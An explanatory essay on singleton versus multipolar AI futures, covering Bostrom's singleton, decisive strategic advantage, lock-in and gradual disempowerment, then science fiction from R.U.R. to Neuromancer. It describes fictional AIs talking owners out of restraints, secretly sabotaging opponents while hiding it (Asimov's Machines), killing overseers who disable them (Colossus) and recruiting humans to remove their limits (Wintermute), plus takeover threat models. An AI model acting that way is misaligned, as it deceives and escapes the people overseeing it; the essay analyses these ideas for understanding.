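# One superintelligence or a society of many: imagined futures of humans living with AI

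## What the two futures are

People who write about a future with advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly picture it in one of two ways. In one, people live among many robots and software systems with different owners. A grocer's robot delivers food, the council's robot sweeps the street, and a family's software negotiates a claim with an insurer's software. If one of these systems does damage, somebody can sue its owner, switch it off or buy from a competitor. In the other, a single system runs the planet. It allocates energy and land, settles disputes and stops anyone from building a rival, and no government, court or competing machine can overrule it.

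Both futures have serious defenders. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect eight billion humans to live among hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision). They think intelligence will grow the way a city does, and they call the forecast of a single godlike mind "almost certainly wrong". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose vocabulary for a planet-running system became standard, thought it more likely than not that a single authority would eventually form. The physicist Max Tegmark included both futures among the twelve scenarios in his book *Life 3.0*, which Conn (2017) summarized in a line or two each in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. In the "libertarian utopia", humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligences coexist peacefully because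 of property rights. In the "benevolent dictator" scenario, everybody knows that an AI runs society under strict rules, and most people think this is good.

### Singletons and poles

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of systems acting as one, that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written largely at Google DeepMind, requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, a group comparable to a whole research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The superintelligence would need perhaps a tenth of the time. Human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a much lower level in the report, reached by a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. The takeoff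 is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and people disagree about whether it would last days or decades.

Bostrom calls the planet-running arrangement a "singleton", a term he borrowed from set theory, where it means a set with one member. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. It must also have effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

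A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten or thwart. Some of Bostrom's other examples have no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, he would count the cultures and their common values together as an agency. He says the same of a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another, provided it spreads until staying outside it would put anyone at too great a disadvantage and is specific enough to coordinate the whole world. World government in the ordinary sense is only one type of singleton, and a government of Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

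A singleton need not look like one, either. Bostrom points out that it could contain an enormous variety of agents who pursue their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions such as basic security. This complicates the contrast between the two pictures, because the street full of separately owned robots could exist inside a singleton. To tell whether it did, a visitor would have to know whether anybody could override all the owners at once and never lose that power.

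The most likely route to such a position is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world against all opposition. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) proposes a more specific test, under which the leader must have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. A company with the best model and most of the market would fail this test if it could not stop a government from sending police to its data centres. How big a lead would be enough depends partly on the offence-defence balance, meaning how hard it is to attack compared with defending. Bostrom thought that surveillance and other security technologies could make a singleton permanently stable. This would be an extreme case of lock-in, where a state of affairs, such as one regime's values, becomes practically impossible to change.

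The terms "unipolar" and "multipolar" come from international relations. According to the EA Forum wiki (2021), scholars in that field call a system unipolar, bipolar or multipolar when the world has one centre of power, two, or more than two, though some people use "multipolar" for anything with more than one. Writers on AI mostly follow the looser usage. A unipolar outcome is a future shaped by one dominant power, and a multipolar outcome is one shaped by several powers that cannot eliminate one another.

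Authors differ on what counts as a pole, which causes a fair amount of confusion. In the draft paper *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future, so their poles are always AIs. In *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, the pole in the unipolar outcome is a nuclear-armed state that secretly reaches superintelligence first and gains a major advantage over other countries. Two people can therefore agree that the future will be unipolar while one fears a dominant AI and the other fears the leader of a dominant country.

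A multipolar outcome also might not last. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* describes one in which AI systems stall before any of them gains a decisive strategic advantage, for example because governments sign a treaty. A later shift of power could still produce a singleton.

### Four questions inside one word

The street of robots is a distributed society, in which many AI systems under separate control share institutions with humans. This is more specific than a multipolar outcome. Two hostile superpowers with one superintelligence each would be multipolar in the loose sense, but hardly anyone would call them a society.

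"Distributed" is a slippery word, because it runs together four questions that can have quite different answers:

1. How many AI systems are there?
2. How many independent parties control them?
3. How different are their goals and designs?
4. What legal and political standing do humans have?

The number of systems is the most visible of these and probably the least informative. Genewein and colleagues note that a computer can copy an AI perfectly, including its memories, so the number of copies depends mostly on the computing budget. They estimate, conservatively in their view, that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years. When they include growth in investment, they calculate that another decade like the last would let someone run, for each AI instance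 possible today, more instances than there are people on Earth. These figures are extrapolations, and the researchers concede that more advanced models may use up much of the gain.

It can be hard to say how many AI systems there are, and it is not obvious that the number matters. Under one definition, a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances working in parallel. Evans and colleagues describe agents that split in two, give subtasks to new copies and then recombine the results.

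Control matters more. A system's controller is whoever can direct it, retrain it or shut it down, even if others object. That may be a household, a company, a state, or the AI itself if nobody else can stop it. Legal ownership is a poor guide to control. A grocer may own a delivery robot, but the manufacturer controls it if the company can change the behaviour of every such robot on the street with an overnight update. Similarly, two competing firms count as one party on any matter where the same government can dictate to both.

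AIs under separate control can still have similar goals or designs. An AI is aligned if its goals fit what the humans affected want, and misaligned otherwise. Suppose fifty households each control their own robot, but all fifty robots run the same model. If that model misreads a certain kind of road sign, all fifty will misread it. This is a correlated failure, in which many systems go wrong in the same way at once because they share a design, training data or a supplier. Similar goals can undo distribution even more thoroughly. In Bostrom's case of converging values, there may be any number of agents and no common owner, and the result is still a singleton.

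The remaining question is what standing humans have, meaning whether they can own things, vote, go to court and refuse, and whether anyone has to take notice when they do. Several of Tegmark's scenarios have exactly one superintelligence, but people's treatment differs completely between them. In the "enslaved god" scenario, humans confine the superintelligence and use it for good or ill. The "gatekeeper" prevents the creation of another superintelligence and otherwise interferes as little as it can. In the "zookeeper" scenario, an omnipotent AI keeps some humans around, and they feel like zoo animals.

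The presence of many AIs does not settle whether humans keep power either. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) objects to treating one dominant agent as the central threat. The risk it describes is that nearly all humans permanently lose power, "whether at the hands of one AI system, or many". Many misaligned systems of similar strength could cause this even while competing with each other. It could also happen without any seizure of power. In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that power-seeking superintelligences would shape the future more or less exclusively, so a world can be multipolar in their sense even if no human is among the poles.

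### A million copies of one model

Suppose one company trains one model and runs a million copies of it. One copy keeps a hospital's accounts, another drafts contracts in Lagos, and thousands more write software. They have different customers and instructions, and on an ordinary day they would look like a large and varied workforce.

There are a million systems, then, but only one controller. The company can change every copy's instructions, retrain the model or withdraw the service, and it needs consent only from a government that can make it comply. The systems also vary little, because all the copies have the same training and the same weaknesses, even though customers give them different tasks. The facts so far leave the standing of humans completely open, since it depends on whether courts, regulators and voters can still bind the company once a million copies of its model do the work.

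The copies would therefore be many workers but a single power. A human workforce of the same size would be less unified, because employees have their own savings, families and votes, and some of them will quit, strike or talk to a journalist. Evans and colleagues observe that a large corporation already has a single legal standing and acts in ways that no individual member fully controls. Copies could be much more unified than a corporation. Human organisations need deep hierarchies partly because people exchange information slowly. Genewein and colleagues argue that copies of one base agent could communicate at very high bandwidth, which would make central planning workable on a larger scale; an AGI chief executive might "in some quite literal sense" talk to every employee. They also describe an economy of AI agents that coordinate through prices and auctions, and they don't predict which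 form will prevail. Different situations may favour different forms, and they regard it as an open research question how much near-identical models gain from working together, given that human groups gain so much from diversity.

Changing the example slightly can change one answer without changing the others. If the company sells the copies to a million households and keeps no access to them, control is spread very widely, but a single design flaw can still make all the copies fail at once. If it keeps control and trains a thousand different models instead of one, the models vary but the company still controls them all. If the copies began to act together against the company's orders, the company would no longer count as a controller, and the copies would count as a single one for as long as they stayed united.

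### The cases in between

Most of the futures people argue about lie somewhere between a single superintelligence that runs the planet and a society of many AIs. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that argues for studying decentralised futures, treats "unipolar" and "multipolar" as the two ends of a wide spectrum. At the unipolar end, a global authority controls a single superintelligent system and keeps the peace by surveillance. At the multipolar end, AI agents, humans and hybrids of the two cooperate through shared protocols, institutions and norms. Between them the essay places a handful of governments with nationalised AI projects, and a wider range of companies, nonprofits and public-interest groups that work through shared initiatives.

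A world of a few rival blocs is the case closest to present-day strategic thinking. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) contrasts a "monopoly" strategy, in which one project secures sole possession of advanced AI, with the "multipolar" strategy it proposes, which adapts deterrence, nonproliferation and containment from the Cold War. The great powers would hold each other in check while keeping AI chips and weaponisable systems away from terrorists and rogue actors. Because only the great powers would share control, a person living inside one bloc might still face a single authority with no rival in reach.

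An oligopoly of AIs resembles the blocs, except that the few powers are AI systems that answer to nobody. A world government that uses AI differs from both because it counts as a singleton if nothing can displace it. Its citizens might have every right that people in a democracy have now, or none. A future can also have one dominant power without superintelligence, as in Tegmark's "1984" scenario, where a human-led surveillance state permanently bans certain kinds of AI research.

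| Future | AI systems | Independent controllers | Goals and designs | Human standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system runs the planet | One, or many instances acting as one | One: the AI itself | One set of goals | Whatever the system allows |
| One company's million copies | A million | One company | Nearly identical | Open; depends on whether law still binds the company |
| World government that uses AI | Any number | One government | The government's choice | From full citizenship to none |
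| A few rival blocs | Any number | A few states | Rival goals, perhaps similar designs | Different in each bloc |
| Oligopoly of AIs | A handful | A handful: the AIs themselves | Different goals | Uncertain; humans are not among the powers |
| Distributed society | Very many | Very many, humans among them | Varied | Rights and property under shared institutions |

The rows run roughly from fewer controllers to more, but human standing does not improve steadily down the table. A democratic world republic is near the unipolar end, yet most people would presumably rather live in it than under five AIs that had no use for them.

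### Late 2026

In late 2026 the world was multipolar, with several developers close together at the frontier and none near a decisive strategic advantage. As one small sign of this, Genewein and colleagues' list of recent AI feats includes candidate refutations of the same computer science conjecture from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Large numbers of agents were also at work. Moltbook, a social media site where AI agents post and reply to one another, opened on 28 January 2026, and Evans and colleagues see it as an early glimpse of the society they expect. *Autoreflection* (2026) calls the site "a uniquely messy corpus", and humans influenced some of what appeared there. But the paper also cites an analysis by the researcher Ning Li, who tried to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour and still found tens of thousands of agents active on the site.

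## How science fiction has imagined living with intelligent machines

Novelists, playwrights and film-makers imagined versions of both futures long before real AI agents existed. Stories about intelligent machines are much older than computers. In Homer's *Iliad*, the smith-god Hephaestus has golden attendants who can think and speak. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a write-up of four workshops from 2017 and 2018, calls this the oldest known story of something like AI. In legend, Hephaestus also made Talos, a bronze giant who patrolled the shores of Crete and threw stones at pirates.

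An author who puts thinking machines into a society has to settle details that a forecaster can leave vague: how many machines there are, how clever they are, who controls them, and what happens when one disobeys. Readers can therefore treat the stories as rough models and look especially at what keeps each world stable and what breaks it. The stories are not evidence about what AI will do, because their authors decide how everything turns out.

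### Servants

The droids of *Star Wars* (1977) are property, and farmers buy them second-hand from scrap dealers to work on farm machinery. There are many droids with many owners, and most droids have one trade. C-3PO interprets, and R2-D2 repairs spaceships. Their minds are roughly human in ability, though in George Lucas's script, *Star Wars (Public Version of Fourth Draft)*, C-3PO modestly describes himself as "not much more than an interpreter".

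In *Star Wars*, owners use hardware to control their droids. According to *Restraining Bolt*, a page on the official *Star Wars* site, the bolt is a small cylinder that limits a droid to the behaviour its owner wants, and a handheld "caller" forces the droid to stop what it is doing and report to its master. Owners can also switch a droid off or erase its memory. In the franchise's background material, most droids start out without real sentience but may develop it with experience, and regular memory wipes prevent this. When Luke Skywalker's uncle hears that the family's new R2 unit claims to belong to somebody else, he tells Luke to have its memory flushed and says, "It belongs to us now."

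The bolt fails almost at once. R2-D2, which is carrying a secret message for Obi-Wan Kenobi, tells Luke through C-3PO that the bolt has short-circuited its recording system and that it might be able to play the whole message if he removed the bolt. Luke decides the droid is too small to run away and takes the bolt off. The message disappears, and by sunset R2-D2 has run away. A machine of fairly ordinary intelligence has talked its owner out of his main safeguard. Later Luke starts to refit C-3PO's bolt, notices that the droid looks nervous, and leaves the bolt on the table.

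Neither decision does Luke's society serious harm, because a single loose droid can't do much. R2-D2 helps bring down the Death Star, but only by delivering information to humans who know how to use it. The society can therefore tolerate a fair amount of disobedience without droid police. The harm may instead be to the owners' characters. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argues in The Technium's *Pets, Aliens, Spirits, and Slaves* that treating AIs as slaves would corrupt the people who did it, whether or not the AIs minded.

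In *The Phantom Menace* (1999), by contrast, many machines share one controller. The Trade Federation invades the planet Naboo with an army of cheap battle droids. As *Battle Droid History Gallery* (2015) explains, they take their commands remotely from a ship in orbit. A defender on the ground sees only thousands of soldiers. Nine-year-old Anakin Skywalker hides in a starfighter, sets off its autopilot by mistake and destroys the control ship from the inside. Every droid on the battlefield stops working, a correlated failure caused by their dependence on one ship.

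In the background material, central control was a way to save money, and later battle droids could act independently. *Battle Droid* (2015) mentions programming glitches that show up as quirks of personality. The larger super battle droids could fight without a control ship, but *Super Battle Droid Biography Gallery* (2015) notes that they sometimes became so fixed on reaching a target that they shoved other droids aside or shot them. In removing the single point of failure, the manufacturers had also removed the single off switch. Whether this was an improvement depends on which side one was on, since the people of Naboo had benefited from the off switch.

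Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", depicts a servant class that revolts. His robots are made of artificial flesh rather than metal. One company, Rossum's Universal Robots, makes them in an island factory and sells them everywhere, and in time they do most of the world's work and much of its fighting. They are strong and remember everything, and order depends on the belief, held by nearly everyone, that they want nothing. Then the company's physiologist, Dr Gall, alters some of the robots to make them more like people. The robots organise across borders and kill every human except Alquist, a builder whom they spare because he works with his hands, as they do.

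When news of the uprising first reaches the island, the general manager, Harry Domin, thinks the company's mistake was to make *universal* robots. He now wants every country to have its own factory, whose robots would have their own colour and language. Humans would encourage prejudice among them, so that robots of each make would hate all the others for life and never unite again.

Domin's plan is an early version of the idea that many different AIs would be safer than many identical ones, and an unusually nasty one, since he wants the robots to be enemies. The robots take control of the island before any national factory can open, so the plan is never tried and the play doesn't refute it. But the play does expose two weaknesses. The designers would have to build in the variety before they needed it, while they still controlled production. And governments had already armed robots and sent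 them to war, so robots that hated each other might have been very dangerous for the humans living among them.

Busman, who looks after the company's business affairs, blames the number of robots. The managers never really chose to make so many. Customers kept ordering them, and the factory kept filling the orders. This part of the play is closer to gradual disempowerment than to a coup. By the time the robots revolt, humans have already stopped working and having children.

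### Fellow citizens

In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* (1987), intelligent machines are citizens of the Culture, a spacefaring civilisation with trillions of human inhabitants. Its drones are robots about as intelligent as humans or somewhat more so, and they have the same rights as people. The Minds are superintelligences, far more capable than humans or drones, that run the ships and the artificial worlds on which most people live. There are a great many Minds, nobody owns them, and each has its own personality and chooses its own name. The Royal Society report calls the series the most sustained fictional treatment of a society governed by benevolent distributed AI.

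Banks's essay "A Few Notes on the Culture" (1994) explains how this is supposed to work. Machines too simple to be conscious do the drudgery, so nobody has to exploit a person or a thinking machine. For humans, work is a hobby. There is hardly any law, but a "slap-drone" follows a murderer for the rest of his life to make sure he doesn't kill again. Anyone may call a referendum on anything, and everyone with a reasonable claim to be affected, human or machine, has one vote.

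Iain M. Banks explains the Culture's stability partly in physical terms. A large ship or habitat can supply everything it needs and can move away, so it would be very hard for a central government to coerce. Abundance also leaves people with little to fight over. When the Culture votes to go to war with the Idirans, a religious empire, a large minority that rejects the war secedes.

The other part of the explanation is the character of the Minds. In the essay, AIs have designed the Culture's new AIs for almost all of its history. The designers work within broad limits, under which a new AI should want to live, to experience and to understand, and should enjoy its own thinking. Banks is in effect assuming that somebody worked out how to align superintelligences, and that the solution has survived thousands of years of machines designing machines. Anyone who uses the Culture as a model of a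 distributed society has to make the same assumption.

The Minds do watch one another. In *Excession* (1996), they shun a ship that reads people's thoughts without permission, and call it by an obscene nickname. The series comes closest to a breakdown in the same novel, when a few Minds conspire to lure a cruel neighbouring species into a war that the Culture is sure to win, and other Minds find out. Humans are used as pawns but otherwise play little part in the conspiracy or its exposure.

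The standard objection to the Culture is that its humans live in comfort but do not rule. Banks knew this and made it the motive of his first hero. Horza, the shape-changer in *Consider Phlebas*, fights for the Idirans, whose religion he doesn't share, because he thinks the Culture already belongs to its machines. The Culture's referendums don't quite resolve the objection, because the Mind that runs a habitat controls its air and transport, knows every resident, and thinks so much faster than they do that it could probably predict a vote and decide how to win it. The real test would be a vote in which the humans overruled the Minds on something the Minds cared about, and Banks never built a novel around one.

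Citizens of the Culture may refuse, leave or live as primitively as they like, so its defenders can fairly say that they have more freedom in daily life than most people in history had under their governments. But all of these freedoms depend on the Minds' continued goodwill, and nobody in the Culture has a way to take power back if that goodwill ends.

### Rulers

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), each human lives alone in an underground cell. A single planet-wide Machine supplies air, food, medicine, music and something much like video calls. Forster never makes it clear whether the Machine thinks. A Central Committee is officially in charge, but it announces changes more than it causes them. Thousands of people each maintain a small part of the Machine, and nobody understands all of it.

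People's dependence on the Machine, and later their worship of it, keeps this order stable until bad maintenance destroys it. Odd noises spoil the music and the bathwater starts to smell. People complain, are told that the Mending Apparatus will deal with it, and get used to each fault in turn. But the Mending Apparatus also needs mending, and eventually the Machine stops and everyone underground dies. Forster's ruler has no rival, no ambition and no ill will, so his story is mostly a warning about relying on a single system that nobody can repair.

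Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) seems at first to be about many separate robots. Underhill sells household robots in a small town, and a competitor arrives with a far better product. Its sleek black humanoids will do everything for a family that signs over its property to them. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm", so they forbid people to drive or use sharp tools. They drug anyone who is unhappy, and if that doesn't work they operate on the brain.

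One machine on a distant planet controls the vast number of humanoids. Their inventor, Sledge, had seen his own world destroy itself in a war, so he made the machine proof against human interference. Now he regrets this and tries to destroy it from Underhill's town, but he fails. The humanoids remove the part of his brain that they blame for his unhappiness, and he wakes up delighted with them. Nothing ever breaks their control, so the story is a case of lock-in to a goal that sounded almost right when somebody wrote it down.

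In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), set in the middle of the twenty-first century, four Machines far cleverer than any human rule the world. Each plans the economy of one of the world's four Regions, though officially it only gives advice. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, is worried about small errors, such as a steel company producing too much and a canal falling behind schedule. He suspects that members of an anti-Machine movement are deliberately ignoring the Machines' instructions.

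Susan Calvin, a psychologist of robots, has a different explanation. The Machines can predict a little disobedience and allow for it, so the errors must be deliberate. Each does little damage but takes influence away from an opponent of the Machines. Asimov's robots obey a First Law against harming humans, which the Machines have extended to humanity as a whole, and they have concluded that humanity would suffer if anyone got rid of them. They won't admit any of this because the knowledge would hurt people's pride. Byerley finds the idea horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful.

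The four Machines follow the same law and reach the same conclusions, so they don't check one another. They rule as one, much like the cultures with converging values that Bostrom was willing to call a singleton. Calvin's optimism depends on the Machines knowing what is good for humanity, which nobody in the story can verify. Machines that merely wanted to stay in charge could have produced the same errors.

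Asimov also invented Multivac, a single giant computer that he used in many stories without keeping its history consistent. In "Franchise" (1955), it questions one representative voter and works out the election result from his answers. In "All the Troubles of the World" (1958), it knows everybody's secrets, prevents crimes, and has grown so tired of the job that it tries to arrange its own destruction. In "The Last Question" (1956), it and its successors grow over trillions of years into a mind in hyperspace that outlives the universe and then starts a new one.

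The software engineer Sean Goedecke thinks the last of these stories gave AI researchers the lasting idea that a big enough computer will become God. He traces the idea to the hardware of the time. Asimov lived in the age of mainframes, when many users shared one enormous machine, and he named Multivac after UNIVAC, a real computer. Today's hardware limits how big a single model can be but makes it cheap to run thousands of copies at once, so Goedecke expects something closer to the Greek gods, who were powerful, fallible and always at odds. His argument is a good reason not to treat Multivac as a forecast, but many machines could still act as a single ruler, as Williamson's humanoids did.

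In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), which Joseph Sargent filmed as *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the ruler starts out as two machines on opposite sides of the Cold War. The United States gives control of its nuclear missiles to a computer called Colossus, which its designer, Charles Forbin, has sealed off so that no enemy can interfere with it. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a connection. In the film, the two begin by exchanging simple multiplication and soon move on to mathematics that no human can follow. Alarmed, the two governments cut the link. Both machines launch missiles, and the governments give in, but one missile still reaches its target.

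After that there is only one system, and it announces that it will prevent war by killing people who disobey. Forbin's colleagues try to disable the warheads during routine maintenance, but Colossus has been watching and sets off two of them in their silos. Each government had counted on the other's machine remaining an enemy, but the machines had more in common with each other than with their owners. A novel is not evidence of whether real AI systems would also join forces. Forbin, like Sledge, made the mistake of preventing people from tampering with the machine, though each had a sensible reason for doing so.

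### A police force for AIs

In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), companies own AIs that are more capable than humans in many ways. An international force, the Turing police, has the job of stopping any of them from becoming too intelligent. The AIs have limits built into their hardware, and one character remarks that every AI has an electromagnetic shotgun wired to its forehead.

In William Gibson's novel Neuromancer, the Tessier-Ashpool family company owns two AIs, Wintermute and Neuromancer, and Wintermute wants the two to merge. It can't remove its own limits, so it recruits a burnt-out hacker named Case, a bodyguard and a damaged ex-soldier to do it. For a long time they don't know who is paying them. The Turing police discover the plan and arrest Case for conspiring to augment an AI, but Wintermute kills the officers by taking over machines around them. The team then breaks through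 the company's defences, a member of the family speaks the password, and the two AIs merge.

The built-in limits work quite well, because Wintermute never gets around them alone. It needs people who will help for money, a cure or a grudge, just as R2-D2 needed a farm boy's help to get past his own restraints. The police are also vulnerable because they depend on human officers, who have to travel to a scene full of equipment that their suspect can control. For most people, nothing obvious happens after the merger. The new entity tells Case that things aren't different, and that it has found another of its kind near Alpha Centauri. In *Count Zero* (1986), Gibson has it break up into many separate beings, so his world goes from two AIs to one and then to many within a few years.

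| World | Machines | Ability | Who controls them | What keeps order | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Star Wars* droids | Very many | About human | Many owners | Bolts, memory wipes, off switches | Owners remove the bolts |
| Trade Federation army | Thousands | Below human | One control ship | Remote command | The loss of the ship |
| *R.U.R.* | Millions | About human | Buyers and one manufacturer | A belief that robots want nothing | Robots with wants, who unite |
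| The Culture | Many Minds and drones | From human to far beyond | The machines themselves | Benevolent Minds, abundance, freedom to leave | Nothing so far |
| "The Machine Stops" | One | Unclear | Nobody, in practice | Dependence and worship | Neglected repairs |
| "With Folded Hands" | One brain, countless bodies | Beyond human | The brain | A directive nobody can change | Nothing |
| "The Evitable Conflict" | Four | Beyond human | Officially humans | The First Law | Nothing |
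| *Colossus* | Two, then one | Beyond human | Two governments, then itself | Nuclear deterrence, then nuclear threats | The machines link up |
| *Neuromancer* | Two that matter, then one | Beyond human | A family company, then itself | Hardware limits and police | An AI hires human accomplices |

In fiction, as in forecasts, the number of machines is a poor guide to how many independent agents control them. Williamson's countless humanoids have a single controller, as do the Trade Federation's thousands of battle droids. The stories with superhuman machines differ from the others in that no human regains control by overpowering or outwitting the machines once they are in charge. Forster's few survivors are free only because the machine that ruled them broke down.

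### What a good plot needs

Some of these patterns come from beliefs about machines, and others from the demands of storytelling. The Royal Society report gives three reasons why fictional AIs so often look like people. In the West at least, people think of humans as the most intelligent animals, so they picture any other intelligence in human form, as they do gods and angels. Machines in stories often do human jobs. And film and television need bodies. Audiences easily sympathise with the robots of *Westworld* because human actors play them. The bodiless AIs the report lists come from prose, among them Forster's Machine, Banks's Minds and the computer in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966).

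The Royal Society's *The stories we all tell about technology* (2017) points out that real AI is often part of a larger system. Its examples include software for detecting breast cancer and for responding faster to floods. AI of this kind would be hard to write into a love story.

Human-level minds are also convenient because a writer can't easily invent the plans of a character much cleverer than any writer, and an audience couldn't follow them. Asimov solved this by having Calvin explain everything in the last few pages. Banks gave his Minds the manners of witty, rather vain people and kept most of their thinking offstage. Suspense also requires that the humans have some chance, so a film-maker with an all-powerful enemy usually has to give it a weakness. The droid army, for example, depends on a control ship that nine-year-old Anakin can destroy.

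Drama also favours extremes and a struggle for control. An analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, presented at a Royal Society workshop, found that control, or its loss, was a recurring motif in films about AI. A revolt gives a screenwriter much more to work with than a world in which humans and machines share control tolerably well. But these preferences are not universal. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts hyper-aggressive Western machines such as the Terminator with Japanese ones that are more often friends or tools, like the robot cat Doraemon. Japanese writers also need plots, so tradition must account for some of the difference.

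Kelly complains on The Technium that science fiction films have only one model for a powerful AI, the overlord that outgrows humans and kills them. He thinks the overlord is highly unlikely and expects thousands of kinds of AI instead, which people will treat variously as pets, aliens, household spirits or slaves. He overstates his point about films, since the AIs in Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013) far surpass humans, do them no physical harm and then leave. But a single enemy does make for a much simpler film than a thousand species of AI with different owners.

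Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known believers in a single dominant AI, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would kill everyone, and they illustrate this with a story about an AI called Sable. In an online supplement, *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, they say that one AI is their best guess and is also "easier to write".

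Yudkowsky and Soares base this guess on the argument that a small difference in design can have an enormous effect. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.98 new ones and explodes if each produces 1.02. Human brains are similar to chimpanzee brains, but only humans built a technological civilisation. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that AI will reach a similar threshold and that one system will cross it first. They also point to AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at Go, and to ChatGPT, and consider each to have been basically alone in its class when it was released. ChatGPT is a mixed example because, as they say, other developers caught up later.

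They concede that there may be no threshold and that competing companies may improve their AIs at the same pace, but they say a story like that would be full of distracting detail about factions of AIs and their internal politics. They also expect the factions to make little difference in the end, since it hardly matters to the victims whether one AI or a group carries out the plan.

Yudkowsky and Soares left out factional politics among AIs to keep their story simple, which is quite reasonable as a way to write a clear story. But people who hope for a distributed society are counting on those politics. They hope that AIs with different owners and goals would expose, outbid and restrain one another. The omission is harmless only if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that this wouldn't save anyone. Jones and Gibson also simplified their stories, each merging two AIs before the end, while Banks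 kept his factions and took ten books to write about them.

### What the droids leave out

The *Star Wars* droids are probably the most familiar picture of a society with many AIs, and in some ways a sensible one. They have different owners, do different jobs and fit into an existing economy. But Lucas gave them human physical and mental limits, which software doesn't have to share.

The droids in *Star Wars* can't easily be in two places. The plot of the first film depends on one droid carrying one set of secret plans across a desert, and on the danger that a farmer will erase the only copy. If droids were software that could be copied, the owner of a good harvest droid could run it in as many bodies as he had, and a memory wipe would achieve nothing if the droid had left a backup somewhere. In *The Rise of Skywalker* (2019), R2-D2 restores C-3PO's memory from a backup after a wipe, but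 nobody suggests using the same data to make a second C-3PO. The rebel robots in Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* can't copy themselves either. They win the war and then discover that they can't make any more robots, because a human has burned the formula.

The droids also live at human speed, and C-3PO talks, walks and reacts about as fast as a person would. In *Her*, by contrast, the AI whom the hero loves, Samantha, admits that she is talking to 8,316 other people at the same time and is in love with 641 of them. Workers who could do that much at once would transform an economy. On the farm where Luke Skywalker lives, he says there are "more than enough droids" to manage without him, but his uncle still wants him for the harvest and hopes to hire more hands next year.

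The droids also hardly improve. In the 1977 film, C-3PO is fluent in over six million forms of communication. By the sequels, set about three decades later, *Restraining Bolt* puts the figure at more than seven million, an increase of about a sixth. Droids don't design cleverer droids either. In *Attack of the Clones* (2002), C-3PO is shocked to find machines making machines in an automated factory, but they are making the usual dim battle droids. Nothing in this world corresponds to a takeoff. In the Culture, by contrast, AIs have been designing AIs for thousands of years, and humans stopped being the cleverest citizens long ago.

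All of the safeguards on the farm depend on these limits. A restraining bolt fits one body, and an owner can supervise a droid only if it thinks at about his own pace and doesn't get better at persuasion. R2-D2 needed only one conversation to persuade one farm boy to remove its bolt. A droid that could copy itself could have tried the same story on every farmer on the planet that evening, and one that could also learn would have kept whichever version worked best.

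## What the stories do to public expectations and to AI models

People who expect machines to turn on their makers may have got the idea from *The Terminator* (1984). The film may also have done so well because people were already uneasy about machines. Writers on AI and fiction often fail to distinguish these two explanations, and some add that stories influence what engineers build.

Different claims about stories and AI need different kinds of evidence. To show that stories reflect what people think, researchers need only survey people and find the same hopes and fears that appear in films. To show that stories change what people think, researchers have to decide who sees which film, because otherwise people who dislike robots may choose to watch films about bad ones. To show that stories affect what gets built, they have to trace an influence on engineers, funders or lawmakers, or on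 the AI systems themselves, which now learn from enormous collections of human writing.

Surveys support the claim about reflection fairly well. The few experiments on film audiences described here had patchy results. The clearest experimental result is about AI models, though the ones tested were much weaker than those most people use.

### What 150 experts thought

The Royal Society review found that popular stories in the English-speaking West tend to give AI a human body and to go to extremes, with AI either ending disease and drudgery or making humans obsolete and perhaps killing them. The society published the review in December 2018 with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge. It drew on workshops with more than 150 experts, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and politicians.

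According to the Royal Society review, many British news outlets illustrate articles on AI safety with the Terminator, partly because journalists in a hurry choose something familiar and alarming. Readers learn little from the picture about whether to fear one superintelligence or many separate AIs. In the films, a single system called Skynet commands the machines, but a metal skeleton with red eyes could just as well be one of many independent robots.

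The review argues that stories influence the public because most people know little about how AI works and have to base their expectations on the products they have used and the stories they have heard. If the stories are too hopeful, people will expect too much and lose confidence when the technology disappoints them. If the stories are too frightening, people may refuse useful tools, and politicians may focus on humanoid robots and neglect biased software.

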